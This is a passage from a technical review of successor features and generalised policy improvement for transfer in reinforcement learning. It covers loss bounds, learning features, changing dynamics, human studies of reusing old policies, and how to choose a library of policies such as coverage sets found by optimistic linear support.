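Four rooms also shows roughly how loose the second guarantee is. The discount factor was 0.95, so $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 40. At most one feature is active at a time, so $\phi_{\max}$ is 1. If the nearest stored weights are 0.5 away, the theorem guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 20, though all twelve objects and the goal together are worth at most 13. Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights densely enough to guarantee good performance everywhere. Getting within 0.1 of every possible set of weights, which limits the loss to 4, would take at least 1,900 stored policies by volume alone. The agent did well with far fewer, so GPI's behavior in practice explains its success better than this bound does.

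In their other test, a simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of twelve targets, only four of which were used in training. Barreto and colleagues combined their method with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The agent soon got close to the best performance on each training target. While learning one target, it also improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on.

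The features in this test were the negative distances from the tip to all twelve targets, so the agent had been predicting its distance to the eight test targets all along, even though it had no policies for them. The result shows that four policies can serve twelve goals when the designer knows all the goals beforehand.

### Rewards the features do not cover

A designer often doesn't know. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to any reward function at all, provided that the dynamics stay the same. Let $r$ be the true reward and let $\hat{r}$ be a weighted sum of the features that comes close to it. The loss is then at most

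$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\max\lvert r - \hat{r}\rvert + \min_j \max\lvert \hat{r} - r_j\rvert + \varepsilon\right)$$

where $r_j$ is the reward that stored policy $j$ was trained for, and each inner maximum runs over all states and actions. Compared with the earlier bound, the new part is $\max\lvert r - \hat{r}\rvert$, the worst error in describing the reward with the available features. Suppose the commuter also cares about noise, which nobody measured, and noise never changes the reward of a step by more than 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving it out adds at most 2 to the loss. The loss grows in proportion to the size of the omission, so a small gap in the features does limited damage.

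The 2018 paper also proposes using the rewards of earlier tasks as features instead of designing features. Suppose one task's reward is coffee plus food, and another's is coffee minus food. Half the sum of these two rewards is the reward for coffee alone, and half the difference is the reward for food alone, so any weighted sum of coffee and food is also a weighted sum of the two task rewards. This works whenever the earlier tasks include as many linearly independent rewards as there are underlying features.

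When the features are the rewards of earlier tasks, each entry of $\psi$ is an ordinary value, the expected return of policy $i$ under the reward of task $j$. Barreto and colleagues chose these features because learning features and successor features at the same time had been unstable in their own trials. Successor features predict the features, so their targets change while the features are still being learned. The features in turn depend on the data, which the agent collects by acting on its successor features. Real rewards remove this circular dependence because they don't change while the agent learns, but the number of features has to equal the number of earlier tasks.

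They tested this in a 3D room that the agent saw in first person, as 84 by 84 pixel images. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Four numbers defined each task, one for each type of object. In the task $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, for example, the agent should collect the first type, avoid the second and ignore the rest. After training on a few base tasks, the agent faced new ones.

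The agent that relied on GPI alone performed very well on the new tasks almost immediately, because it only had to learn the four weights. Agents that learned each task in the ordinary way caught up with it on some tasks and overtook it on others. A third kind of agent started with GPI and then trained a new policy for each task, and it performed best on almost every task. Although the base tasks had only positive rewards, GPI also did well when some objects had negative rewards, in some cases much better than the alternatives.

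In a further test, the researchers picked base tasks that didn't distinguish the third type of object from the fourth, then tested the agent on tasks where the two had different values. Performance dropped on some of these tasks, but usually only slightly, which fits the extended bound.

Even when the features span all the rewards of interest, the stored policies may not be useful. Barreto and colleagues consider base tasks that all penalise objects instead of rewarding them. The features would span the same set of rewards, but the best policy for every base task would be to stand still, which doesn't help on tasks that reward collecting objects. They left open how to choose a set of policies that works well for all rewards, a question that later work takes up.

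### One policy's predictions under another policy's reward

In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an early critique, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) object that successor features, like the successor representation, are tied to one policy, while a new reward usually calls for a different one. In their example, a change in the best action at one state also changes the successor features of the state before it.

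They tested the idea on a 10 × 10 grid with an agent that kept training a single set of successor features. When the goal moved by one cell, the old and new policies were nearly the same, and the agent recovered much faster than one using stored values. When the goal moved around the four corners of the grid, the agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for the agent using stored values, but exploration was reset to fully random each time the goal moved. With the share of random actions fixed at 30%, the agent learned the way to the first corner but then failed to reach any of the others within the 200-step limit. It found the goal easily when the goal came back to a place like the first.

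Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features are unsuitable for transfer and provide only a starting point for finding a new policy. This seems right for the agent they tested, which kept no library of policies, overwrote its predictions whenever its policy changed, and never used GPI. An agent that used GPI with a stored policy for each of the four corners would have done at least as well as the best of those policies once it knew the new weights.

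The objection is still partly right. If the best policy for the new reward isn't in the library, its successor features aren't either, and the agent has to learn them, as happened with the mixed bundle in the coffee example. Barreto and colleagues' four-room agent started a new set of successor features for each of its 250 tasks. A library gives such an agent a better starting point, and how much better depends on which policies are in it.

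In *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2018) study model features, which compress the description of a state while keeping what the agent needs to predict future rewards. They show that a certain way of learning successor features amounts to learning such a compression, and argue that it suits transfer between tasks with different rewards and transitions.

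### Rewards that are not weighted sums

When reward is a weighted sum of features, more of a feature is always better or always worse. Suppose a robot measures its distance to a marker and its owner wants it to stay about 5 metres away. No weight on distance can express this preference, and successor features don't contain enough information to check whether a policy satisfies it. A policy that stays at 5 metres has the same expected total distance as one that is at 0 or 10 metres with equal chance at every step. Their successor features are therefore identical, even though the second policy is never at the distance the owner wants.

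Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, solve this by storing more than an average. For each possible value of the features, their agent predicts the discounted amount of time that the policy will spend there:

$$\xi^{\pi}(s,a,\phi) = \Pr(\phi_{t+1} = \phi) + \gamma \Pr(\phi_{t+2} = \phi) + \gamma^2 \Pr(\phi_{t+3} = \phi) + \dots$$

The probabilities are for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. To get the policy's value, the agent multiplies each prediction by the reward for those features and adds up the results:

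$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{\phi} R(\phi)\, \xi^{\pi}(s,a,\phi)$$

The reward $R$ can now be any function of the features. For the commuter who is content with either good coffee or good food, the agent predicts how often each of four combinations will occur (neither, coffee only, food only, both). It can then assign them rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1. GPI works as before, with a similar guarantee that uses the distance between reward functions instead of the distance between weights.

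The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no features have 32, and twenty have more than a million. For measurements such as distance, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda divided each feature into bins and made a separate prediction for each bin. This limits the number of predictions but works only if the reward is a sum of separate terms, one per feature. The method could represent a reward for being about 5 metres from marker A plus a reward for being about 2 metres from marker B, but not a bonus for achieving both at once.

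They tested the method in a version of four rooms where the objects had a colour and a shape. In some runs, each combination of colour and shape had its own random reward. When a weighted sum could describe the rewards almost exactly, with an average error of 0.125, ordinary successor features earned about as much as the new method. At an average error of 1.625, they earned less than half as much. A large misfit can even make transfer harmful. In a driving task with preferred distances to three markers, ordinary successor features did worse than plain Q-learning, which had no transfer.

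The new method did better even when rewards were ordinary weighted sums of the features, and also on single tasks with nothing to transfer, perhaps because $\xi$ is easier to approximate than $\psi$. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda found the two methods roughly equivalent when agents had to learn the features and rewards from experience instead of being given them.

### Learning the features

In the 2016 four-room experiment, some agents had to learn their own features. They spent the first 20 tasks collecting data with plain Q-learning, then fitted a small neural network with one shared set of features and separate weights for each task. These agents reached good performance faster than the agent with perfect hand-made features. Barreto and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-made features were zero almost everywhere, while the learned ones were active over most of the space and gave the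 agent something to learn from at every step.

That approach fixes the features after the first 20 tasks, so they can't represent anything new in a later reward. An agent could keep refining its features, but then it could no longer use its library of stored policies. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda point out that the successor features stored for old policies would predict features the agent no longer uses.

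Features learned from scratch can also collapse. An agent normally trains $\psi$ by shrinking the gap between the two sides of its Bellman equation. If it can also adjust the features, it can close the gap completely by making them the same in every state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single feature that always equals 1, the prediction $\psi = 10$ is perfect everywhere, since $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$. The training error is zero even though the feature contains no information.

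*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training the network on the error in its Q-values. Because Q-values depend on the rewards the agent receives, constant features no longer give zero error when rewards differ between states. The features come from the part of the network that encodes each state and are scaled to a length of 1. The method holds them fixed while it fits the weights to the reward, because adjusting both at once can make learning unstable.

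### Training on both sides of the equation

Even with fixed features, a neural network may learn $\psi$ badly. The standard update treats the target $\phi + \gamma\psi(s',a')$ as fixed and moves the prediction $\psi(s,a)$ towards it. Because the same network produces both, each update also moves the target, and the two can oscillate or drift apart. This makes GPI less reliable, since both guarantees weaken as the error $\varepsilon$ grows.

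In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) adjust the network by accounting for the effect on both the prediction and its target. This has a known drawback when the dynamics are random. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state where the right prediction is 0 or to one where it is 10, and ignore discounting and immediate features. The right prediction before the action is 5, but the squared error against either outcome is 25. The network can reduce this error by pulling the 0 and the 10 towards each other, which makes both of them wrong. If the agent averages over $N$ sampled next states before computing the error, the 25 shrinks to $25/N$ on average. This requires several samples of what could follow the same action, which Shrirao and colleagues had to get from the simulator in one of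 their environments.

The researchers compared the method with standard training in five environments: a four-room grid, a simulated arm and three mazes. After training on all the tasks in turn, the full-gradient agent had an average return of 3.38 in four rooms, against 0.41 for standard training. It scored 71.71 against 38.68 on the arm and 24 to 39% higher in the mazes, and each step took no longer. When the researchers sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one in four rooms and on the arm, averaging over five next states improved the final scores by a further 17 to 31%.

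The final evaluation used the same tasks the agents had trained on, so it measures how well an agent keeps and combines what it has learned, not how it does on a reward it has never seen. The reward collected during training is a better measure of transfer, and those results were mixed. The full-gradient agent collected 2.7 times as much in four rooms, 9 to 13% more in the mazes and about the same on the arm. Each configuration had only three runs.

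Shrirao and colleagues prove that versions of their method that draw a random task at every update converge in a world with finitely many states and known rewards. The proof doesn't cover the version that scored best, which learns the tasks one after another. The versions closer to those in the proof came second and third in every environment. Under the theorem's conditions, these versions settle where small adjustments no longer reduce the training error, but that error may still be large.

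### When the dynamics change too

The methods described so far depend on fixed dynamics. One attempt to relax this, *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021), treats the successor features from an old environment as noisy measurements of those in the new one. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, instead describe the dynamics, like the reward, as a weighted sum. One set of weights, $w$, represents the agent's preferences, and another, $p$, represents the dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is. The agent learns a table of predictions $\tau$ for each stored policy and computes values as $p^{\top} \tau\, w$.

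The separation is less clean than it is for rewards, because a stored policy's predictions assume the dynamics it trained under. New weights $p$ correct only the first step, and the predictions for every later step still follow the old dynamics. Nikulski and colleagues extend the guarantee on GPI's loss to cover this error, with a bound that reduces to the earlier one when the dynamics match. A mismatch in the dynamics is multiplied by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 1,800 for $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 20 for a mismatch in the reward. Having one stored policy from a similar environment isn't enough, because GPI might act on any policy in the library, and a single one with badly outdated predictions can make it choose a bad action.

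The test was a 3 × 4 grid with a good exit, a bad exit and a small penalty for each step. The agent trained on four versions, which combined a high or low chance of slipping with a high or low step penalty. The researchers then evaluated it on 620 combinations, all but four of them new, and it chose the best action in 93.6% of states. A network of universal successor features, which covers many policies at once but has no input for the dynamics, chose the best action in 86.7% after training on the same four versions.

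Both agents received the true reward weights during the test, but only the robust agent also received the slipperiness of the floor. The best route passes next to the bad exit in the safest version of the grid and takes a longer way round in the most slippery one, so an agent without that information has to compromise between the two routes. A variant of the robust agent trained with only one step cost, but with both levels of slipping, still chose the best action in 91.3% of states, even though its value estimates were the least accurate of all.

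## How people behave when only the reward changes, 2017 to 2026

Barreto and colleagues designed successor features for machines, but the same ideas lead to testable predictions about people. An agent that stores predictions about the future adapts well to some changes and badly to others, and psychologists have looked for the same pattern in human choices.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

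*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple version of the test. Participants watch two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. Say that A leads to B and then to C, which pays 10, while D leads to E and then to F, which pays 1. In a second phase the sequences start from B and E, so nobody sees A or D again, and the experimenter changes one of two things:

- In reward revaluation, B still leads to C and E to F, but now C pays 1 and F pays 10.
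- In transition revaluation, C still pays 10 and F still pays 1, but now B leads to F and E leads to C.

Participants then choose between starting at A and starting at D. The right answer is D in both conditions.

An agent that relies on stored values has learned a value of 10 for A and 1 for D. It visits neither in the second phase, so it picks A whatever has changed. A planner combines what it learned in the first phase (D leads to E) with what it learned in the second, and picks D. Because an agent that relies on stored values chooses wrongly in both conditions, researchers traditionally treated both as tests of planning.

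With the successor representation, the value of A drops as soon as the agent learns that C's reward has dropped, as in the three-state chain. But when B starts leading to F, the agent corrects only its row for B. It still expects A to end in C, because it would have to pass through A again to correct the row for A.

| What the agent stores | Choice after a reward change | Choice after a transition change |
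|---|---|---|
| Values | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
| Successor representation | D (right) | A (wrong) |
| A model of the dynamics | D (right) | D (right) |

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two behavioural studies in which people adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to changed transitions. Neither an agent that relies on stored values nor an ideal planner would show this difference. People still adjusted somewhat to changed transitions, so the results fit an agent that combines stored predictions of future states with some planning better than one that relies on those predictions alone.

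Another explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the example above, ignoring discounting, one repeat of the changed rewards would move the planner's estimates to 1.9 for C and 9.1 for F, so it would switch to D. After one repeat of the changed transitions, it would still give B a 70% chance of leading to C. It would then value A at 7.3 and D at only 3.7, and wrongly keep choosing A. A second repeat would be just enough to make it switch to D. An agent with the successor representation would keep choosing A after any number of repeats of the changed transitions, unless it rehearsed the step from A to B. A longer second phase would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

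That study also includes policy revaluation, where new experience turns the worst path into the best one. This resembles the side branch added to the three-state chain.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) examines how people acquire such predictions by comparing how well different learning rules explain their reaction times as they follow long sequences. A successor representation combined with a simpler prediction based on how recently each item had appeared explained the reaction times best. The estimates also suggested that people use eligibility traces, which are short-lived records of the states just visited. Traces let new information about the end of a sequence reach several earlier states on the same trip, whereas the basic rule passes it back one state per trip. Traces still wouldn't let the agent pass the revaluation test, because a trip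 that starts at B leaves no trace at A.

### Choosing among old solutions

*Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) tested whether people keep several old policies and choose among them when the reward changes, which revaluation tests don't show. Participants made two decisions in a row. The outcomes had several features, and the reward for each feature changed from one task to the next.

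One study compared people with standard planning and stored-value agents, and with two algorithms built for changing tasks. One algorithm uses successor features and generalised policy improvement (GPI). The other is a universal value function approximator, a single function that takes the preference vector as an extra input and tends to give similar values for similar vectors.

These algorithms predict the same choice in most cases, so the new task has to be one where their predictions differ. The amounts in the following table come from a task that Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues used to screen volunteers in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025). The training prices for the three goods were (1, -1, 0), (-1, 1, 0), (1, -2, 0) and (-2, 1, 0). Suppose the prices then change to (1, 1, 1).

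| Option | Amounts of the three goods | Best under any training prices? | Value under (1, 1, 1) | Value if the third good is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 0, 0) | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | (30, 30, 160) | No | 220 | 60 |
| 3 | (100, 100, 0) | No | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | (0, 100, 70) | Yes | 170 | 100 |

A planner that remembers everything takes option 2. An agent that re-evaluates only the two policies that won in training takes option 4. A value function approximator was never trained with a price on the third good, so nothing in its training would lead it to give that good any weight. If it extrapolates linearly from the first two prices, it takes option 3. An agent that stored separate values for each old task has no values for the new one and has to guess.

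Tomov and colleagues ran three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, and found evidence that people carry over previously learned policies to the new task. Their claim covers only participants who were able to learn the task. But Hall-McMaster and colleagues note that a minority in that study behaved more like the value function approximator.

### Gems, cities and reuse

Hall-McMaster and colleagues then scanned the brains of 38 people while they played a trading game. On each trial, participants saw prices, some of them negative, for three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed amount of each gem. These amounts were the reward features, the prices were the preference vector, and the profit was the reward.

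The game had six blocks, and the cities' gem amounts changed between blocks. Each block began with 32 training trials, in which participants saw what they had collected and earned. Two of the cities were best under the training prices, and the other two brought losses or small profits. Participants then completed 20 test trials with new prices and no feedback, mixed with 16 more training trials. Under every set of test prices, one of the two formerly poor cities was the best.

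| Test prices | Profit from the better old solution | Profit from the best city |
|---|---|---|
| (2, -1, -1) | 80 | 90 |
| (-1, 1, 1) | 160 | 180 |
| (1, -1, 1) | 180 | 200 |
| (1, 1, -1) | 240 | 250 |

People reused an old solution, meaning one of the two cities that had been best in training, on 68.81% of test trials, compared with 50% expected from random choice. When they did, they picked the better of the two under the new prices 92.86% of the time, so habit alone doesn't explain the reuse. They earned an average of 147 points per test trial, compared with about 77 for random choice.

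Always choosing the better old solution would have earned 165 points per trial, and always choosing the best city would have earned 180. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that people therefore had little to gain by reconsidering the cities they had rejected. People might have reconsidered those cities if the rewards there had been much larger.

The agent in this comparison is also narrower than full GPI, which considers every available action and uses stored policies only to predict what happens afterward. Each trial of this game has only one decision, so there is nothing afterward to predict. A GPI agent that had learned all four cities' gem amounts would therefore choose the best city, just as a planner would. Hall-McMaster and colleagues predict reuse by assuming that the agent remembers and evaluates only the winning cities. Their result supports reuse of old solutions, but it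 doesn't show that people follow the full GPI rule.

The experiment also doesn't rule out planning with an incomplete memory. The third gem had a price of zero in all the training tasks, so people had little reason to learn how many each city held. Someone who considered all four cities but ignored that gem would choose the better old solution under the first three sets of test prices and switch to the best city under (1, 1, -1). On that test, participants split evenly between the better old solution and the best city. Half of them matched the reuse account throughout, and the other half matched it only in part. Hall-McMaster and colleagues point out that a value function approximator could also produce this pattern, and that the experiment can't distinguish reuse from planning with a partial or noisy model.

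After the scan, participants estimated how many gems each city had held in the last block. Their estimates were not detectably more accurate for the winning cities than for the others, which is weak evidence against the partial-model account. But people who remembered the formerly poor cities less accurately reused old solutions more (a correlation of 0.49), as we would expect if they avoided those cities because they had forgotten what was there.

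### Traces in the brain

Hall-McMaster and colleagues examined whether old solutions came to mind during the test. They trained statistical classifiers on brain activity from the training trials to recognise which of the four cities a participant was viewing, then applied them to the test trials. If the activity carried no information about the cities, each would get a probability of 25%.

Evidence for the better old solution averaged 28.07% in occipitotemporal cortex, which processes what people see, and 25.85% in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people select actions to suit the context. These margins were small but statistically reliable across participants. In both regions, this evidence was also stronger than the evidence for the city that was now best.

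A classifier might detect the city that a person is about to choose. When the researchers excluded the trials on which participants chose that city, the signal disappeared in prefrontal cortex but remained in the visual region. The signal in the visual region was already present when the cities appeared on the screen, whereas on training trials it emerged 3.75 seconds later, partly because blood flow lags behind neural activity. So people seem to have recalled some old solutions before they saw the options. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual region also reused the better old solution more often.

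Another prediction of the account failed. If people work out the profit from stored gem amounts, brain activity might carry information about those amounts. Hall-McMaster and colleagues expected to find this information in the medial temporal lobe and orbitofrontal cortex, which other researchers have linked to predictions about future states. They didn't detect it there or in the other two regions. The average evidence for the relevant amounts was 8.37% in the medial temporal lobe and 8.28% in orbitofrontal cortex, compared with a chance level of 8.33%.

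This may be a failure of measurement. The classifiers for amounts were trained on a different task from the previous day, and in the medial temporal lobe they couldn't identify the amounts even in that task. People could also have worked out the answer to each test once and then repeated it, since every test came up five times per block. Still, the scans support only the part of the account in which old solutions become active when prices change. They give no direct evidence that people evaluate those solutions with stored features.

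### A case where planning fits better

Ludwig, Siegel and Schulz (2025), in *Multi-task Learning in the Human Brain*, reached a different conclusion with a similar task. Their 42 participants collected fruit for animals whose different tastes they had already learned. On each trip through the market, participants made two left-or-right decisions and passed two fruits. The fruits stayed in place for nine trials. Participants fed one, two or three different animals during the first six trials and a new animal in each of the last three.

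The researchers compared a planner that learned where the fruits were, an agent that stored values separately for each animal, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture was the best fit for the most people during training (26), but the planner was the best fit for the most people when new animals arrived (24). The agent with only stored values was never the best fit for anyone. People who fed more kinds of animal in training also explored more of the market, and they did worse in training but better on the new animals.

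The comparison did not include an agent that chooses among old solutions, so it doesn't show that planning explains the choices better than reuse does. The market had only four possible routes, so someone who had tried them all and remembered the pair of fruits on each could choose as well as a planner without needing a map of the junctions. The two accounts differ less as people remember more routes.

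### Carrying structure into new surroundings

People also transfer knowledge when more than the reward changes. In *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization*, Luettgau, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people sequences of scenes, each combining two pictures, such as a boy and a ball. The two pictures changed in separate patterns. In the first phase, one group saw a repeating loop of four pictures combined with a line of six shown in order, back and forth. For the other group, the loop had six pictures and the line had four.

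Both groups then saw new pictures arranged in a loop of four and a loop of six. Participants predicted the next picture more accurately for the loop length they had seen before. This advantage appeared in the earliest trials, and a second sample of 137 people gave similar results.

People had also learned the two patterns separately, at least in part. When asked about combinations that had never appeared in a sequence, they answered 62% of questions correctly in the first phase and 66% in the second, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

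An ordinary successor-feature model can't explain the advantage from the first phase, because it stores predictions about particular pictures and has to start again when the pictures change. Luettgau and colleagues built a version that pairs each old picture with a different new one, choosing the pairing that makes the two sets of predictions most alike. It then uses the old predictions to fill in the new ones. Some version of this model fit 94.2% of participants best.

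This experiment didn't change the reward, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for stored predictions in a familiar environment. It does show that people also learn patterns they can apply to things they have never seen.

Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case, in which some of the old features remain, in *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*. Forty people learned the order of animal enclosures in one part of a zoo, then planned trips through another part with different animals. Each animal ate a food pellet with a particular shape and texture, and both parts used the same shapes and textures. For some participants, the shapes came in the same order in both parts but the textures did not. For the others it was the reverse. Nobody told either group about the overlap.

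Accuracy was 7.68 percentage points higher when the old order still applied, and the benefit was greatest early on. In that period, activity in the entorhinal cortex, part of the medial temporal lobe, was also more similar between the two parts of the zoo when people could reuse the old order. An agent with predictions about whole animals would have to start again in the new part. If it had separate predictions for shapes and textures, it could keep whichever set was still correct, but it would have to find out which set that was. Adjusting the weights in a preference vector would not do this.

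### From choices to what people store

Fitting models to people's choices shows only which of the tested models predicts those choices best. The 94.2% figure from Luettgau and colleagues comes from comparing three kinds of successor model, two of which could not transfer anything. Another mechanism for recognising familiar patterns might predict the choices as well or better.

Luettgau and colleagues fitted each model to each participant and then used the fitted models to simulate choices. Even with the best-fitting settings, the two models without transfer didn't reproduce the advantage for the familiar loop, so neither fully explains the behaviour.

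Testing more participants won't distinguish two models that predict the same choices. In the gem game, the total number of gems that a policy collects is the amount in one city, so successor features are the same as ordinary memories of what each city holds. A longer task could distinguish them, such as one where a route passes three cafes and yields six cups of coffee. Someone with a model of the route could say how many cups came from each cafe, but someone who stored only the total could not. Hall-McMaster and colleagues propose asking participants this kind of question. If people chose well between routes but answered wrongly about the individual stops, that would be evidence that they stored totals. Right answers would be harder to interpret, since people might remember the stops and still choose by the total.

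## Which policies to store, 2018 to 2026

GPI can only combine policies that the agent has already learned, so its performance on a new reward depends on which policies are in the library. In the coffee-and-food problem, GPI missed the mixed bundle because neither the coffee-only policy nor the food-only policy would take it. The four-room agent avoided this problem by storing a policy for nearly every task it met. An agent with less time or memory has to choose which policies to store, usually before it knows what rewards it will face.

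### Two policies on a grid

In the DeepMind article, Barreto and colleagues tested a library of just two policies, one that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. The environment was a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects, and each object the agent picked up was replaced by another in a random place. The researchers varied the weights to create tasks that ranged from avoiding coffee, through seeking both, to avoiding food, including one where the agent should seek coffee while avoiding food. They report that the agent adapted quickly to all of them.

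Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, used the same kind of grid to test how much performance depends on which two policies are stored. They tested 17 tasks, each defined by a set of weights, and excluded tasks where the agent should avoid both types of item. The usual pair, in which each policy seeks one type and ignores the other, failed on tasks that required seeking one type and avoiding the other. A pair in which each policy seeks one type and avoids the other did well on all 17 tasks, and adding up to three more policies made no difference.

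This happens because GPI values paths using the stored policies' successor features. A policy that ignores food will walk over some on its way to coffee, so its successor features might predict three coffees and two foods. With weights of 1 for coffee and -1 for food, that future is worth only 1. GPI can steer the agent around an adjacent food item, but it values every path as if the agent will stop avoiding food one step later. The successor features of a policy that avoids food predict three coffees and almost no food, which is much closer to what a careful agent can get.

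The DeepMind article calls the usual pair's behaviour on the task of seeking coffee and avoiding food "reasonable", which is hard to reconcile with calling it a failure. The assessments probably differ partly because the article compares the agent with a Q-learner that has just started learning, while Alver and Precup compare it with a better pair.

### One policy per feature

Alver and Precup call the better pair a set of independent policies. To build such a set, the agent trains one policy for each feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others. Alver and Precup prove that with $n$ features, these $n$ policies are enough for GPI to collect the highest possible total reward under any weights.

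The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic, since a random slip could land the agent on an item it is trying to avoid. Each feature must be either zero or a fixed positive amount, and there must be a path that visits every source of one feature without touching the others. Total reward is also undiscounted, so a policy that takes a long detour around every food item scores the same as one that walks straight to the coffee.

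The coffee-and-food problem violates these assumptions. Its two stored policies each collect one good and none of the other, as the recipe requires, but GPI still fails to select the mixed bundle. On the grid, an agent that goes for coffee first can come back for the food, but in the coffee-and-food problem each exit closes off the other two, so no path visits every source of coffee.

Alver and Precup also tried rewards that aren't weighted sums, such as one for collecting all items of one type before the other. They trained a controller that changes the preference vector from state to state, an idea from the Option Keyboard. With the independent pair, the controller learned faster than with the usual pair and eventually matched a DQN agent trained directly on the task.

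### Coverage sets

Another approach is to store a coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every preference vector of interest. An agent with this set never has to learn another policy for those preferences.

The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives several rewards, such as one for speed and one for saving energy, and users want different trade-offs between them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) shows that when users' preferences are weighted sums of the rewards, this is the same problem as transfer with successor features. The reward features are the objectives, and a policy's successor features are its expected totals for each objective.

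Researchers in that field often look for the Pareto frontier, which is the set of outcomes that no other outcome beats on one objective without losing on another. In the coffee-and-food problem, the frontier consists of (30, 0), (28, 28), (20, 30) and (0, 40), with coffee listed first. A coverage set for weighted sums can be smaller. Here it can omit (20, 30), which is on the frontier because it has more food than (28, 28) and more coffee than (0, 40), but is not the best choice under any weights. It beats (28, 28) only when food has more than four times the weight of coffee, and at those weights (0, 40) beats both.

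### Finding a coverage set

Optimistic linear support finds such a set without trying every possible preference vector. Alegre and colleagues adapted it to successor features. It works on weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, so with two features the weights are $(w, 1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight on coffee.

The agent starts with the extremes. With all the weight on coffee, the best policy collects (30, 0), which is worth $30w$ at other weights. With all the weight on food, the best policy collects (0, 40), which is worth $40(1-w)$. If the agent had to choose one of these policies, it would choose food for small $w$ and coffee for large $w$. The two tie when

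$$30w = 40(1-w), \qquad w = \tfrac{4}{7}$$

At this tie, each policy is worth only about 17.1. The agent trains a policy for these weights and finds the mixed bundle (28, 28), which is worth 28 whatever $w$ is. Adding this policy to the library creates two new ties. The mixed bundle ties with food at $w = 0.3$, where $40(1-w) = 28$, and with coffee at $w = 14/15$, where $30w = 28$. The agent trains at both of these weights and finds nothing worth more than 28, so it stops.

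| Weight on coffee | Best value in the library beforehand | Best value after training | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30 | (30, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | (0, 40) |
| 4/7 | 17.1 | 28 | (28, 28) |
| 0.3 | 28 | 28 | None |
| 14/15 | 28 | 28 | None |

Three policies are therefore enough for every mixture of coffee and food. Checking the ties is enough to show this. Between neighbouring ties, one stored policy is the best in the library, and its value is a straight line in $w$. The best achievable value is the highest of many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the best achievable value and the stored policy's value is therefore largest at one of the two ties, so if there is no gap at either $w = 0.3$ or $w = 14/15$, there is none between them. The same argument works with more features, where the ties become corners of a surface.

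The word "optimistic" refers to how the agent decides which tie to try first. For each tie, it works out the highest value that its results so far don't rule out. After the third round, its results rule out any policy that collects more than 30 coffee or 40 food, or that is worth more than 28 at $w = 4/7$. A policy that collected 19 coffee and 40 food would just satisfy all three limits, and at $w = 0.3$ it would be worth 33.7. That leaves room for an improvement of 5.7, compared with 1.7 at $w = 14/15$, so the agent tries 0.3 first. The order doesn't affect the final set, but it matters if the agent runs out of time.

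### What the guarantee covers

Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI with a complete coverage set is optimal for every preference vector in the range, because the library already contains a best policy for each vector and GPI never does worse than any policy in the library. An agent with a complete set therefore doesn't need GPI, since it could pick the best stored policy at the start and follow it.

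GPI helps while the set of policies is incomplete. With only the coffee and food policies, choosing one at the start loses up to 10.9, at $w = 4/7$, while GPI loses at most 5.5, at $w = 0.75$. Optimistic linear support picks its next task by evaluating the stored policies individually, so it may use a round of training on a task where GPI was already doing fairly well.

The procedure stops after a finite number of rounds, which grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the coverage set plus the number of ties in the finished set. Here that sum is three plus two, which matches the five rows of the table. If training finds policies that are only within some margin of optimal, the finished set is within the same margin. The guarantee holds for the mix of starting states the agent trained with. The set can be very large in a complicated environment.

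The restriction to non-negative weights rules out dislikes, such as a dislike of food. Alegre and colleagues say that it loses no generality, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. That is true, but such scaling can't make a negative weight positive. To cover dislikes, a designer would have to list every feature a second time with its sign reversed, which doubles the number of features and could add many more policies.

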